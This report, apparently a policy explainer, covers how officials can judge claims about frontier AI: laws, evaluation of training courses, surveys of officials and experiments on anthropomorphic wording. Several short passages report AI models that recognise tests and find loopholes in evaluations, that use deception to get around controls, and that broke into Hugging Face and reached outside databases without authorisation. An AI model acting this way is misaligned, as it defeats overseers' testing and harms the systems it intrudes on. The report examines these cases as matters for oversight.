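# What Non-Technical Officials Need to Understand About Frontier AI to Oversee It Well

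## Who oversees frontier AI, what they decide, and how training can be judged

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write text, answer scientific questions and produce software, whereas most older AI systems did a single job. The officials who make and apply the rules for these models are legislators and their staff, civil servants, regulators and judges, and few of them have technical training in AI. California, New York and Illinois have now enacted laws on frontier models (John Bailey, *Regulating the Frontier*, AEI, 2026), and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules against model providers in August 2026.

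Most of the claims officials have to weigh come from the companies that make the models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how California's law has the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the disclosures. This checking works only if someone in government can tell a well-supported claim from a badly supported one. Universities and governments offer officials short courses in AI. Stanford HAI's *Policymaker Education*, for example, lists a multiday boot camp for congressional staff and programmes for state, federal and foreign officials. How useful a course can be depends first on what the officials taking it have to decide.

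### What each kind of official decides

Legislators typically have to decide which models a law should cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models based on the computing power used to train them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any later training. It classes frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million as large and requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

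SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of computing operations meets those standards fairly well but is less useful as a measure of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains in ability came increasingly from later training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger initial training runs. SB 53 counts later training but not computing at the time of use. Developers can also pass on much of a strong model's ability by training a smaller model on its outputs, a technique called distillation, sometimes with as few as 1,000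 examples. Legislators are more likely to expect to revise the law's computing threshold if they understand that it is only a rough proxy for danger.

Regulators more often start from a document that a company has written. In the EU the regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers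 of models in the Act's "systemic risk" class received additional questions.

California's SB 53 gives similar work to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The agency also reviews incident reports, which can be technical. For example, an incident is reportable if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

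A developer might write that its tests found no sign that a new model gives novices expert-level help with biological weapons. A regulator may learn very little from this, even if it is true. The testers may have tried for only an afternoon, or left on filters that an attacker would get around. The safety report adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Finding no sign of an ability is also weaker than ruling it out, and a regulator has to notice which of the two the developer claims. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help with biological weapons.

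Some information reaches officials only informally. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside any test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

Judges encounter AI both as evidence and as the subject of lawsuits. In an example of AI evidence from the law firm Steptoe, the defence in a fraud trial offers a forensic accounting report to show that the prosecution's theory does not fit the data. An AI system trained on millions of financial records produced the report, and the judge has to decide whether the jury may see it. The US Federal Rules of Evidence do not directly address such material. A proposed Rule 707 would have filled the gap. A draft note in the Advisory Committee on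 Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) explained that courts would regulate machine output before trial "in essentially the same way as expert testimony", so a judge would have to ask whether the system's method was reliable and had been applied reliably to the case.

The committee held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In June 2026, the parent committee declined to act and sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer. By the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, with disagreement even over how to define AI. For now, each federal judge has to work from the general rules.

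Lawsuits against AI companies are moving faster than AI regulation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) follows families in a San Francisco court who allege that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and in some cases suicide. Whatever the merits of these cases, a judge hearing one needs some idea of how a product comes to produce sentences that nobody at the company wrote.

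### How developers make a frontier model

The process starts with pretraining. Developers gather and filter an enormous collection of text, images and sound, much of it from the internet, and run it through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a "weight". A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely next time. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

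Developers can train the base model further on chosen examples of the work they want, such as a large set of radiology images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the score comes from people's feedback on which answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check directly whether a proof holds or code passes its tests. The same methods train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and use more computing power as a result. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

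An AI system also includes software around the model. Filters block harmful requests or answers. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file store or a command line. The model outputs an instruction, such as to open a web page. The software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model outputs the next instruction. A model running in this loop towards a goal is called an agent. An agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, because a mistake in its output may delete a file or make a purchase before anyone sees it.

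An official reading a test report therefore has to ask exactly what the testers evaluated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes, for example, between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Test results for one may not hold for the other.

No one writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line. In ordinary software, an engineer who finds a fault can usually trace it to an instruction and change it. A frontier model's behaviour depends on a vast number of weights set by training, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly. A harmful answer does not mean that somebody programmed the model to give it, but the developer still contributed to it by choosing the data, the scoring, the filters, the amount of testing and the release date. Developers cannot read the weights and certify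 that a behaviour will never occur, so their assurances rest largely on tests and are only as good as those tests.

Learning from examples also helps to explain why models are so uneven. A model's abilities depend on what its training covered and how well the scoring worked, so it can fail at simple tasks that we would expect anyone with its other skills to manage. Mathematics and code offer plenty of training material and answers that are easy to check exactly. Models tend to do worse in languages that are rare in the training data. This is only part of an explanation, since nobody can reliably predict from the training where the gaps will fall. The safety report, whose evidence ends in 2025, described systems that did very well on expert-level science questions but miscounted objects in a picture, misjudged how objects sit in space, or let one small error spoil a long piece of work.

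Small changes in a task can affect a model's performance as much as large ones. A primer from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, describes skin-cancer models that scored highly on a standard image collection but much worse when researchers tested them on darker skin. Those were narrow medical systems, but the same caution applies to frontier models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and the model may perform very differently on a slightly different task.

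Even so, as of December 2026 the strongest models have settled long-standing open problems in mathematics, and as agents they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ziosi notes that models have also found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An official whose knowledge of AI comes from a course two years ago is likely to underestimate what these systems can do. Officials who have seen only the best demonstrations will overestimate how consistently the systems perform.

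### What counts as evidence that a course worked

People who run training usually sort the evidence of whether it worked into four categories devised by the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick, which the US Office of Personnel Management explains in an archived guide, *Training Evaluation*. "Reaction" is what participants thought and felt about the training, "learning" is the gain in knowledge or capability, "behaviour" is what they do differently at work, and "results" are the effects on the organisation. For a course on AI oversight, a satisfaction form would measure reaction and a test would measure learning. A change in behaviour might be that an official reading a company's safety report now asks which version the company tested, and results would be better oversight decisions.

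Evidence about training gets scarcer as it gets more relevant. Eugene Monaco wrote in the PDP Communiqué, a University at Albany publication, that almost all organisations measure reaction and learning, very few measure behaviour, and far fewer measure results. Even when someone does measure results, they are hard to attribute to a course. *Evaluation level and type*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), notes that outside factors obscure the true cause of good or poor performance. Attribution is harder for legislation than for a business, because a statute has many authors and takes years to show its effects, and there is no otherwise identical case in which California passed the same bill without the boot camp.

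How evaluators compare people matters as much as what they measure. If a class averages 11 right answers on a test of 20 claims about AI before a course and 14 after it, the scores alone don't show why they rose. The participants may have remembered the questions, read the news that week, or learned how this sort of test works. In a randomised trial, people are assigned by chance to take the course or wait, and both groups sit both tests. If the waiting group goes from 11 to 13, the estimated effect of the course is about one extra right answer instead of three.

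A randomised trial can show only whether a course caused a change in the outcomes it measured. A trial that asks participants how confident they feel can prove that the course raised their confidence, which may be a bad result. It also leaves open whether the gain lasts until the next bill or carries over to claims unlike those on the test. For officials, the most useful study short of following real decisions would probably assign participants at random and test them on realistic claims they have not seen before. Researchers would also have to define what counts as a better score, and the obvious definitions are wrong.

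### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

An official sees 20 claims about AI systems, 10 sound and 10 unsound. She takes a course and then sees another 20 of the same kind.

| | Sound claims accepted (of 10) | Unsound claims accepted (of 10) | Right verdicts (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 9 | 7 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| After the course | 6 | 4 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

If the test had contained only unsound claims, the course would look like a success, because she now catches six instead of three. If it had contained only sound claims, the course would look harmful. Testing her on both shows that she has become more sceptical of everything but no better at discrimination, the ability she needed to tell sound claims from unsound ones. If she had finished by accepting 9 sound claims and 4 unsound ones, she would have had 15 right, and the course would have taught her something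 about AI.

Researchers who train the public to spot false news have argued over this distinction for some years. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two analyses in which a popular training method called "inoculation" left people more sceptical in general but no better at telling true from false. Its proponents answered with an analysis of 33 experiments in which people did get better at telling them apart. The participants were judging news, not safety claims, so neither result transfers directly to officials. But the dispute could only arise because many studies had used measures that mix general scepticism with the ability to tell true from false. Altay and Pfänder set out to correct this by re-analysing the data from this literature.

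Signal detection theory can separate them. It assumes that each claim gives the judge some impression of soundness, that sound claims give stronger impressions on average but with a good deal of overlap, and that the judge accepts every claim above a cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the two sets of impressions. A person can move the cut-off without learning anything, and even subtracting one acceptance rate from the other does not fully remove its influence. In the example, that difference is 20 percentage points both times (90 minus 70, then 60 minus 40), yet under the theory's standard assumption that impressions follow bell curves, the distance between the two sets falls from 0.76 to 0.51. A drop of that size is well within chance on so few claims, but it would matter in a large trial. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* makes the corresponding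 point about average ratings and shows that the flaw has led researchers to see improvements that were not there. It recommends using the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsound one. This requires participants to rate claims on a scale, since yes-or-no answers lose the ranking.

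Extra scepticism is sometimes what a regulator needs, because accepting a false safety claim may do far more harm than questioning a true one. Whether it helps depends on the harm each error does and on how common unsound claims are. If 18 of every 20 claims that reach her desk are sound, the same shift towards scepticism would cut her right verdicts from about 17 to 12. If only 2 are sound, it would raise them from about 7 to 12. Where to set the cut-off is a policy choice that a head of office can change with a memo, so the case for a course has to rest on making officials better at telling sound claims from unsound ones.

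Officials' existing views can also affect which claims they doubt. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "myside bias", the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing views, from the ability to discern truth and the general threshold for accepting claims. A legislator who already fears AI may accept exaggerated warnings and reject sound reassurances, while an enthusiast may accept unsound reassurances and reject sound warnings. A fair test for officials would therefore include unsound claims that overstate the danger as well as ones that understate it.

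Calibration is the other half of good judgement: the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated official calls 80% likely to be sound, about 80% are. This matters in practice because an official who knows that she is unsure can call in an expert or ask for another test. The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

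Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the official gives to claim i being sound, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is sound and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the formula squares the errors, confident mistakes raise the score much more than cautious ones. Giving 90% to a claim that turns out to be unsound adds 0.81 to the sum, while giving it 60% adds 0.36.

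Suppose the official in the example gives 90% to every claim she accepts and 10% to every claim she rejects. With 12 right and 8 wrong, her score is (12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. If she makes the same 20 verdicts but says 60% and 40%, which is about how often she is right, her score improves to (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.24. A course could produce that improvement by teaching her how unreliable her judgments are and nothing else about AI. The gain would be real and probably worth having, but a trial that reported only the Brier score could not show whether participants had become better at judging claims or had only adjusted their confidence to match their accuracy.

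## What surveys show about officials' knowledge of AI

Researchers who survey officials about AI mostly ask how well informed they feel and whether they use it. The answers don't measure discrimination or calibration, but they do show whether officials think they need help and whether anyone has offered them any.

### How well informed officials feel

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports two surveys of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The surveys used separate random samples, one in spring 2022 (524 complete replies) and one in May and June 2023 (504 complete replies), before and after ChatGPT's release. Officials rated whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their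 position now. Across both samples, 52% felt inadequately informed and 30% felt adequately informed (the paper's main text gives the first figure as 54%). The question had no "don't know" option, so officials with no idea what such a decision would involve still had to pick a point on the scale. Most officials (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

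On several other questions, at least a fifth of officials answered "don't know": 26% on international conflicts, 24% on the probability of a war between great powers, 22% on the US economy, 21% on bias and discrimination, and 20% on inequality. These answers should not be counted as wrong, because the questions were about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, which experts also struggle to forecast. An official who admits to not knowing may have better judgement than one who picks an answer.

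Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two samples, but Hatz and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the extra attention to AI had not made officials feel better prepared. People can reasonably favour regulating a technology without feeling able to write the rules.

British MPs were no more confident. YouGov questioned 108 of them between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 6% thought existing regulators had the skills and expertise to regulate AI, while 69% lacked confidence in them. The 6% figure measures MPs' opinion of regulators rather than the regulators' ability, and most of these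 MPs did not claim to understand AI's effects on citizens and society.

Both surveys are now out of date. In mid-2023 the best-known AI systems were chatbots, and no AI agent could do software work that takes a person a day. The general election in July 2024 also replaced about half of the members of the House of Commons.

More recent surveys of legislators are smaller or vaguer. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on an anonymous March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of Ohio's General Assembly. Most used AI in their legislative work, but 38% were undecided about whether government operations should use it more. Among the Democrats, 73% wanted regulation to come from the federal government, compared with 28% of the Republicans. Those percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case one Democrat's answer shifts the party's figure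 by almost seven points. The six questions were about use and policy, and a legislator can know a good deal about AI and still be undecided about policy.

Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its MPs and staff to plan their training. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), which summarises an April session, 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical considerations around AI and 47% the privacy concerns, while 92% called for continuous training. The assessment also found "widespread misconceptions", though the summary does not list them or explain how the assessors identified them.

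Civil servants have also rated their own knowledge of AI. In a study by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, about 84% called it basic or intermediate and 3% called it advanced, according to Poland Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Training Urgently Needed in Poland's Public Administration, Experts Say*. The 84% figure doesn't separate basic from intermediate, the distinction that matters most to anyone planning a course. Apolitical (2026), which runs online courses for public servants, reports that 5,000 of them in 26 countries completed its AI Readiness Check in 2025. GovInsider's *Apolitical develops AI self-assessment tool for public officers in diverse roles* describes the check as a self-assessment, and people who seek out such a tool probably differ from colleagues who don't.

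### Judges' use of AI and access to training

The best recent evidence comes from a survey of US federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a five-minute survey in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 serving in the bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals courts. They received 112 replies (22.3%). Linna believes it is the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

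Just over 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. Legal research was by far the most common task.

Jaitley and colleagues also asked judges whether court administrators had provided training on AI tools. In response, 45.5% said no and another 15.7% weren't sure. About three quarters of those who were offered training attended it. Only 16.7% of district judges, who preside over federal trials, had attended training, compared with 40% of magistrate judges. The question was about training in how to use AI tools, so even the judges who attended may have learned little about assessing AI evidence.

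Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts on administration, knew of no state court system that specifically required AI training for judges. A few county courts in California did require it.

The federal survey did not test what judges knew, but their written comments give some idea. The judges repeatedly mentioned one failure, that AI tools invent cases. One described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a legal memo and got one that cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. Another wanted to use AI on Lexis or Westlaw, trusting those services to find real cases. Jaitley and colleagues point out that specialised legal tools can reduce the risk of fake citations, but that other errors, such as misstating what a case decided, are harder to remove. A judge who checks only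 that a case exists would miss those errors. Knowing about fake citations also does little to help a judge decide whether the method behind an AI-generated accounting report is reliable enough for a jury to see the result.

### Who replies, and how accurately they answer

Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way for a question that splits the federal judges evenly. This margin accounts for chance in who ended up in the sample, but not for any difference between the 112 judges who replied and the 390 who didn't. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to use AI, the true share of users among all 502 would be about 38%, instead of the 62% found among those who replied. If none of them used it, the share would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Those extremes are very unlikely, but we don't know whether the survey overstates or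 understates AI use. Judges who use AI may have found the survey more interesting, or they may have preferred not to reveal that they use it.

The choice of whom to survey can matter even more. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the National Center for State Courts studied judges identified as early adopters, and all of them used generative AI. The finding is useful for learning how enthusiasts work, but not for estimating how many judges use AI.

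For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got replies from 129 offices, about 2%. The sample roughly matched state legislators as a whole on sex and length of service, though Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. The people who replied may still have been unusually interested in AI. Staff could also answer for a legislator, and the survey measured knowledge only by asking how much respondents had heard about AI. Among those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

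The paper came out in January 2026, but Jacobson and colleagues collected the replies before ChatGPT existed. The definition of AI they gave respondents mentioned spam filters, skin-cancer diagnosis and running warehouses, but not chatbots. Anyone who goes by the publication date could easily mistake the results for legislators' current views of frontier AI.

Self-reporting adds errors even when people try to answer honestly. In the federal survey, 38.4% of judges said they never used any of the listed tools in their work, but two questions later 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen judges contradicted themselves, including three who had just reported using a tool every week. Jaitley and colleagues deliberately did not define AI, and one judge asked whether text prediction would count.

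Records of what officials do can provide a check on surveys. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that researchers in Scotland and Sweden ran AI detectors over 4,200 motions submitted to the UK Parliament since 2022. The share with AI-assisted text rose from 3.5% at the start to 15% in 2026, and none of the MPs involved had disclosed it. Detectors make mistakes, an MP may not know how an aide drafted a motion, and an MP who doesn't mention AI in a motion might still report using it in a survey. Still, I expect surveys of politicians to undercount AI use.

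Nearly half of French public servants have never used AI at work, according to a Google-sponsored study reported by Euronews (Min, 2026). At the French National Assembly, 41% of administrative staff were using AI tools in 2025, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Even perfect figures on use would be a poor guide to what officials know about AI, because someone who uses a chatbot every day will probably notice that it invents facts but may have no idea how a safety test could miss a dangerous ability.

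These surveys do not show whether older officials feel less informed about AI than younger ones. About 70% of the local officials who gave a birth year were born in 1965 or earlier. Hatz and colleagues tested whether age was correlated with officials' expectations and policy views, and found only that older officials were very slightly less likely to expect more surveillance. They did not test this for how informed officials felt, and the federal survey did not ask judges their age. The surveys therefore give course organisers no good reason to assume that younger officials need less training.

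### Felt knowledge and tested knowledge

None of these surveys reports scores on factual questions about AI, and no published study appears to have tested a sample of legislators, regulators or judges on such questions. Zambia's assessment may have come closest. So nobody can say whether the 30% of local officials who felt adequately informed knew more than the 52% who did not. They may have, but people who have learned a little about a subject are sometimes overconfident.

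Surveys of officials lack tests of knowledge, although usable questions exist. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public, asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the AI company Anthropic and deepfakes, and classed people who got all three right as having "high knowledge". Researchers have also developed and validated longer tests of AI literacy that cover generative AI. Three easy questions would not show whether an official can read a company's safety report critically, but adding them to a survey of officials would at least show whether those who feel informed know more.

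A survey of American judges about scientific evidence suggests how large the gap in officials' knowledge of AI could be. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled in the Daubert case that federal judges must act as "gatekeepers", who check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The criteria it suggested included falsifiability (whether a test could show the theory to be wrong) and the method's error rate (how often it gives a wrong result). Many states adopted the same approach. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of a national sample of 400 state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever rule their own state followed, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate.

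Judges can support a role without claiming the knowledge it requires, so the survey does not directly compare what they thought they knew with what they knew. "Clear understanding" is also a demanding standard, and in a real case a judge would have time to read and lawyers to explain the concepts. But nonresponse cannot explain the result. In the first part of the survey 71% of judges responded, and in the second 81%. Even if every judge who declined had understood falsifiability, fewer than half of the full sample would have understood it. Researchers would have missed this problem if they had asked only whether judges should screen scientific evidence.

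More recent results on forensic science are better. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did. Because of their training, they may know more than most judges. Researchers could use the same approach for AI by asking judges how often a legal research tool misstates what a case decided and comparing their estimates with measured rates.

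## Describing AI as if it were a person: text studies and experiments

Officials who have never taken a course on AI probably learn much of what they know from news stories, company announcements and draft bills, which often describe AI systems as if they were people. In these texts algorithms "decide", models "hallucinate" and chatbots "apologise". Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human traits, such as understanding or intention, to something that is not human. Some policy groups want officials to stop describing AI this way. Their advice on drafting laws is good, but experiments give much less support to the claim that the wording misleads readers. An official who takes the advice too literally can also misunderstand what AI systems do just as badly.

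### The case against human-like language

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the case to legislators against describing AI in human terms. It uses the example of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that only matched patterns in what people typed, but whose users credited it with empathy. If people react that way to such a simple program, they will probably do the same with any system that a headline or a bill describes in human terms. A legislator who reads that "the AI decided" to refuse someone a benefit may picture the machine as the decision-maker. But people chose the training data, the objective and the score below which an application fails, and an agency chose to act on the output. A law can make any of them responsible if its drafters recognize the part they played.

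Verbs such as "sees" and "recognises" cause a different problem, because a regulator can't tell from them what a system has to do or how it could fail. Brookings compares a contract for a system that can "see an apple" with one that specifies the image conditions, the required performance and the errors the buyer will tolerate, and an inspector could test a system only against the second.

The remedy is to name the people involved and use verbs for operations that someone can check, such as "score", "rank" and "detect". Brookings applies this to the phrase "AI verifies identity", suggesting that a statute name the contractor, the developer, the training data and the thresholds. Written out for a law on benefits, the result might look like this:

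> The agency's contractor runs a face-matching program from a named developer. The program compares the applicant's photograph with the one on file and scores their similarity. If the score falls below the agency's published threshold, an employee checks the application within five days. Every year the contractor tests the program on ordinary photographs and reports how often it matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

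The original three-word phrase doesn't name anyone who can be held responsible. With the longer version, an inspector can look up the threshold, count the errors and find out whether an employee ever checked anything. Legislators also have to settle questions they could skip with the short version, such as who sets the threshold and what happens to people who fall below it.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the US privacy organisation EPIC, argue in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* that human-like language serves AI companies' interests because it makes their products sound more capable and draws attention away from the developer when a product does harm. They would rather people wrote that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" than that it changed its mind, and they want the law to treat chatbots as products.

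The best evidence for this comes from cases where professionals drew a specific false conclusion. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes two. In January 2026, several large news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls, or that xAI was fixing its safeguards. xAI had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", Reuters apparently took the output for the company's position, and other outlets followed Reuters. A regulator who believed those stories would have thought the company had admitted the fault and begun a review.

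The other case is a copyright complaint against Google, in which lawyers for two publishers wrote that Google's model Gemini had "confirmed" that its training data included a particular novel. People can usually remember whether they have read a book, but a model has no access to its training data after training, so its answer is very poor evidence of what the data contained. The publishers' law firm replied that the complaint also relied on long passages that Gemini had reproduced word for word, which is much better evidence.

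Both mistakes support the worry about anthropomorphism, but the misleading first-person text came from the product each time. More careful language in statutes or news stories would not have prevented either mistake.

### How a comparison steers a legal question

Even without human-like verbs, descriptions of AI are likely to involve comparison, because lawyers usually deal with a new technology by likening it to something the law already covers. In *AI is Like…*, a review from the legal research institute LawAI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including "brain", "stochastic parrot", "weapon" and "the new electricity", and listed what each one leads policymakers to emphasise.

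One of the clearest examples is liability for false or unlawful chatbot output. Section 230 of a 1996 US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court treats a chatbot as a search engine, the company behind it may get some of that protection. If the court decides that the chatbot does much more than a search engine, it may treat the company as an "information content provider", legally responsible for every answer. LawAI points out that the second reading would make many chatbots much less profitable. Neither comparison involves treating the chatbot as a person.

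Analogies matter in copyright disputes too. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures, which makes the output sound like a mash-up of stolen work. Critics preferred the analogy of an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which suggests that training either falls outside copyright or counts as fair use. Some judges have instead compared training with human learning. Part of this dispute is factual, because experts can examine how much of its training data a model can reproduce. A judge who asks them to do so depends less on which lawyer has the better analogy.

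Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's preferred term, "product", is on the list too. Its advantage is that product-safety law is already directed at manufacturers. But LawAI warns that a product framework can miss risks that arise during development, as well as harms to fundamental rights that don't look like consumer harms. The first gap matters a lot for frontier AI because the internal models that SB 53 covers may never be sold.

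Analogies can influence people's policy views without fully determining them. LawAI cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, but most of them still wanted law-and-order policies.

### Experiments that change only the wording

If human-like language misleads people, it should change what they think about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 US adults between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of news articles and explainers. The pages were about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on services such as Netflix. Each set of pages had a human-like version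 and a plain version with the same content. Readers of the human-like version were told that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain version were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

The questions covered five topics: who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind.

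Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With both subjects combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect. The last, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The danger articles did change people's views. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a more negative opinion of AI's effect on society and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing.

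This is the best test of the argument so far, and it gives officials real evidence that a few human-like verbs in a briefing do little immediate harm. The evidence is weaker on responsibility, the subject that matters most to Brookings and EPIC. The survey asked people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. The worry about "the AI decided" is that it makes readers forget the developer, but the survey reminded them by listing the developer as an option. The danger articles didn't shift the rankings of users or developers either, so the study doesn't show that a reading session could have shifted them. When Hou and colleagues looked only at the language-model texts, the results for the AI's own responsibility and for loss of control were inconclusive.

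Some of the drop in confidence in safety testing might also come from the questions themselves, because they differed before and after the reading and everyone got them in the same order. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

Two other experiments did find effects on responsibility. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 US students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital. In one version, the AI "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the AI generated a recommendation and the company was more prominent. The average responsibility ratings were nearly identical. On a scale up to 100, students gave the AI 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second,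 and they gave the company 72.1 and 69.3, a difference in the opposite direction from the theory. An effect appeared only in statistical models that accounted for students' experience with AI, where those with little experience blamed the AI more when the text presented it as an agent. This would be worrying if it held up, since many officials also have little experience with AI. But the sample is small and the result depends on the choice of statistical model, so it justifies little more than a larger study.

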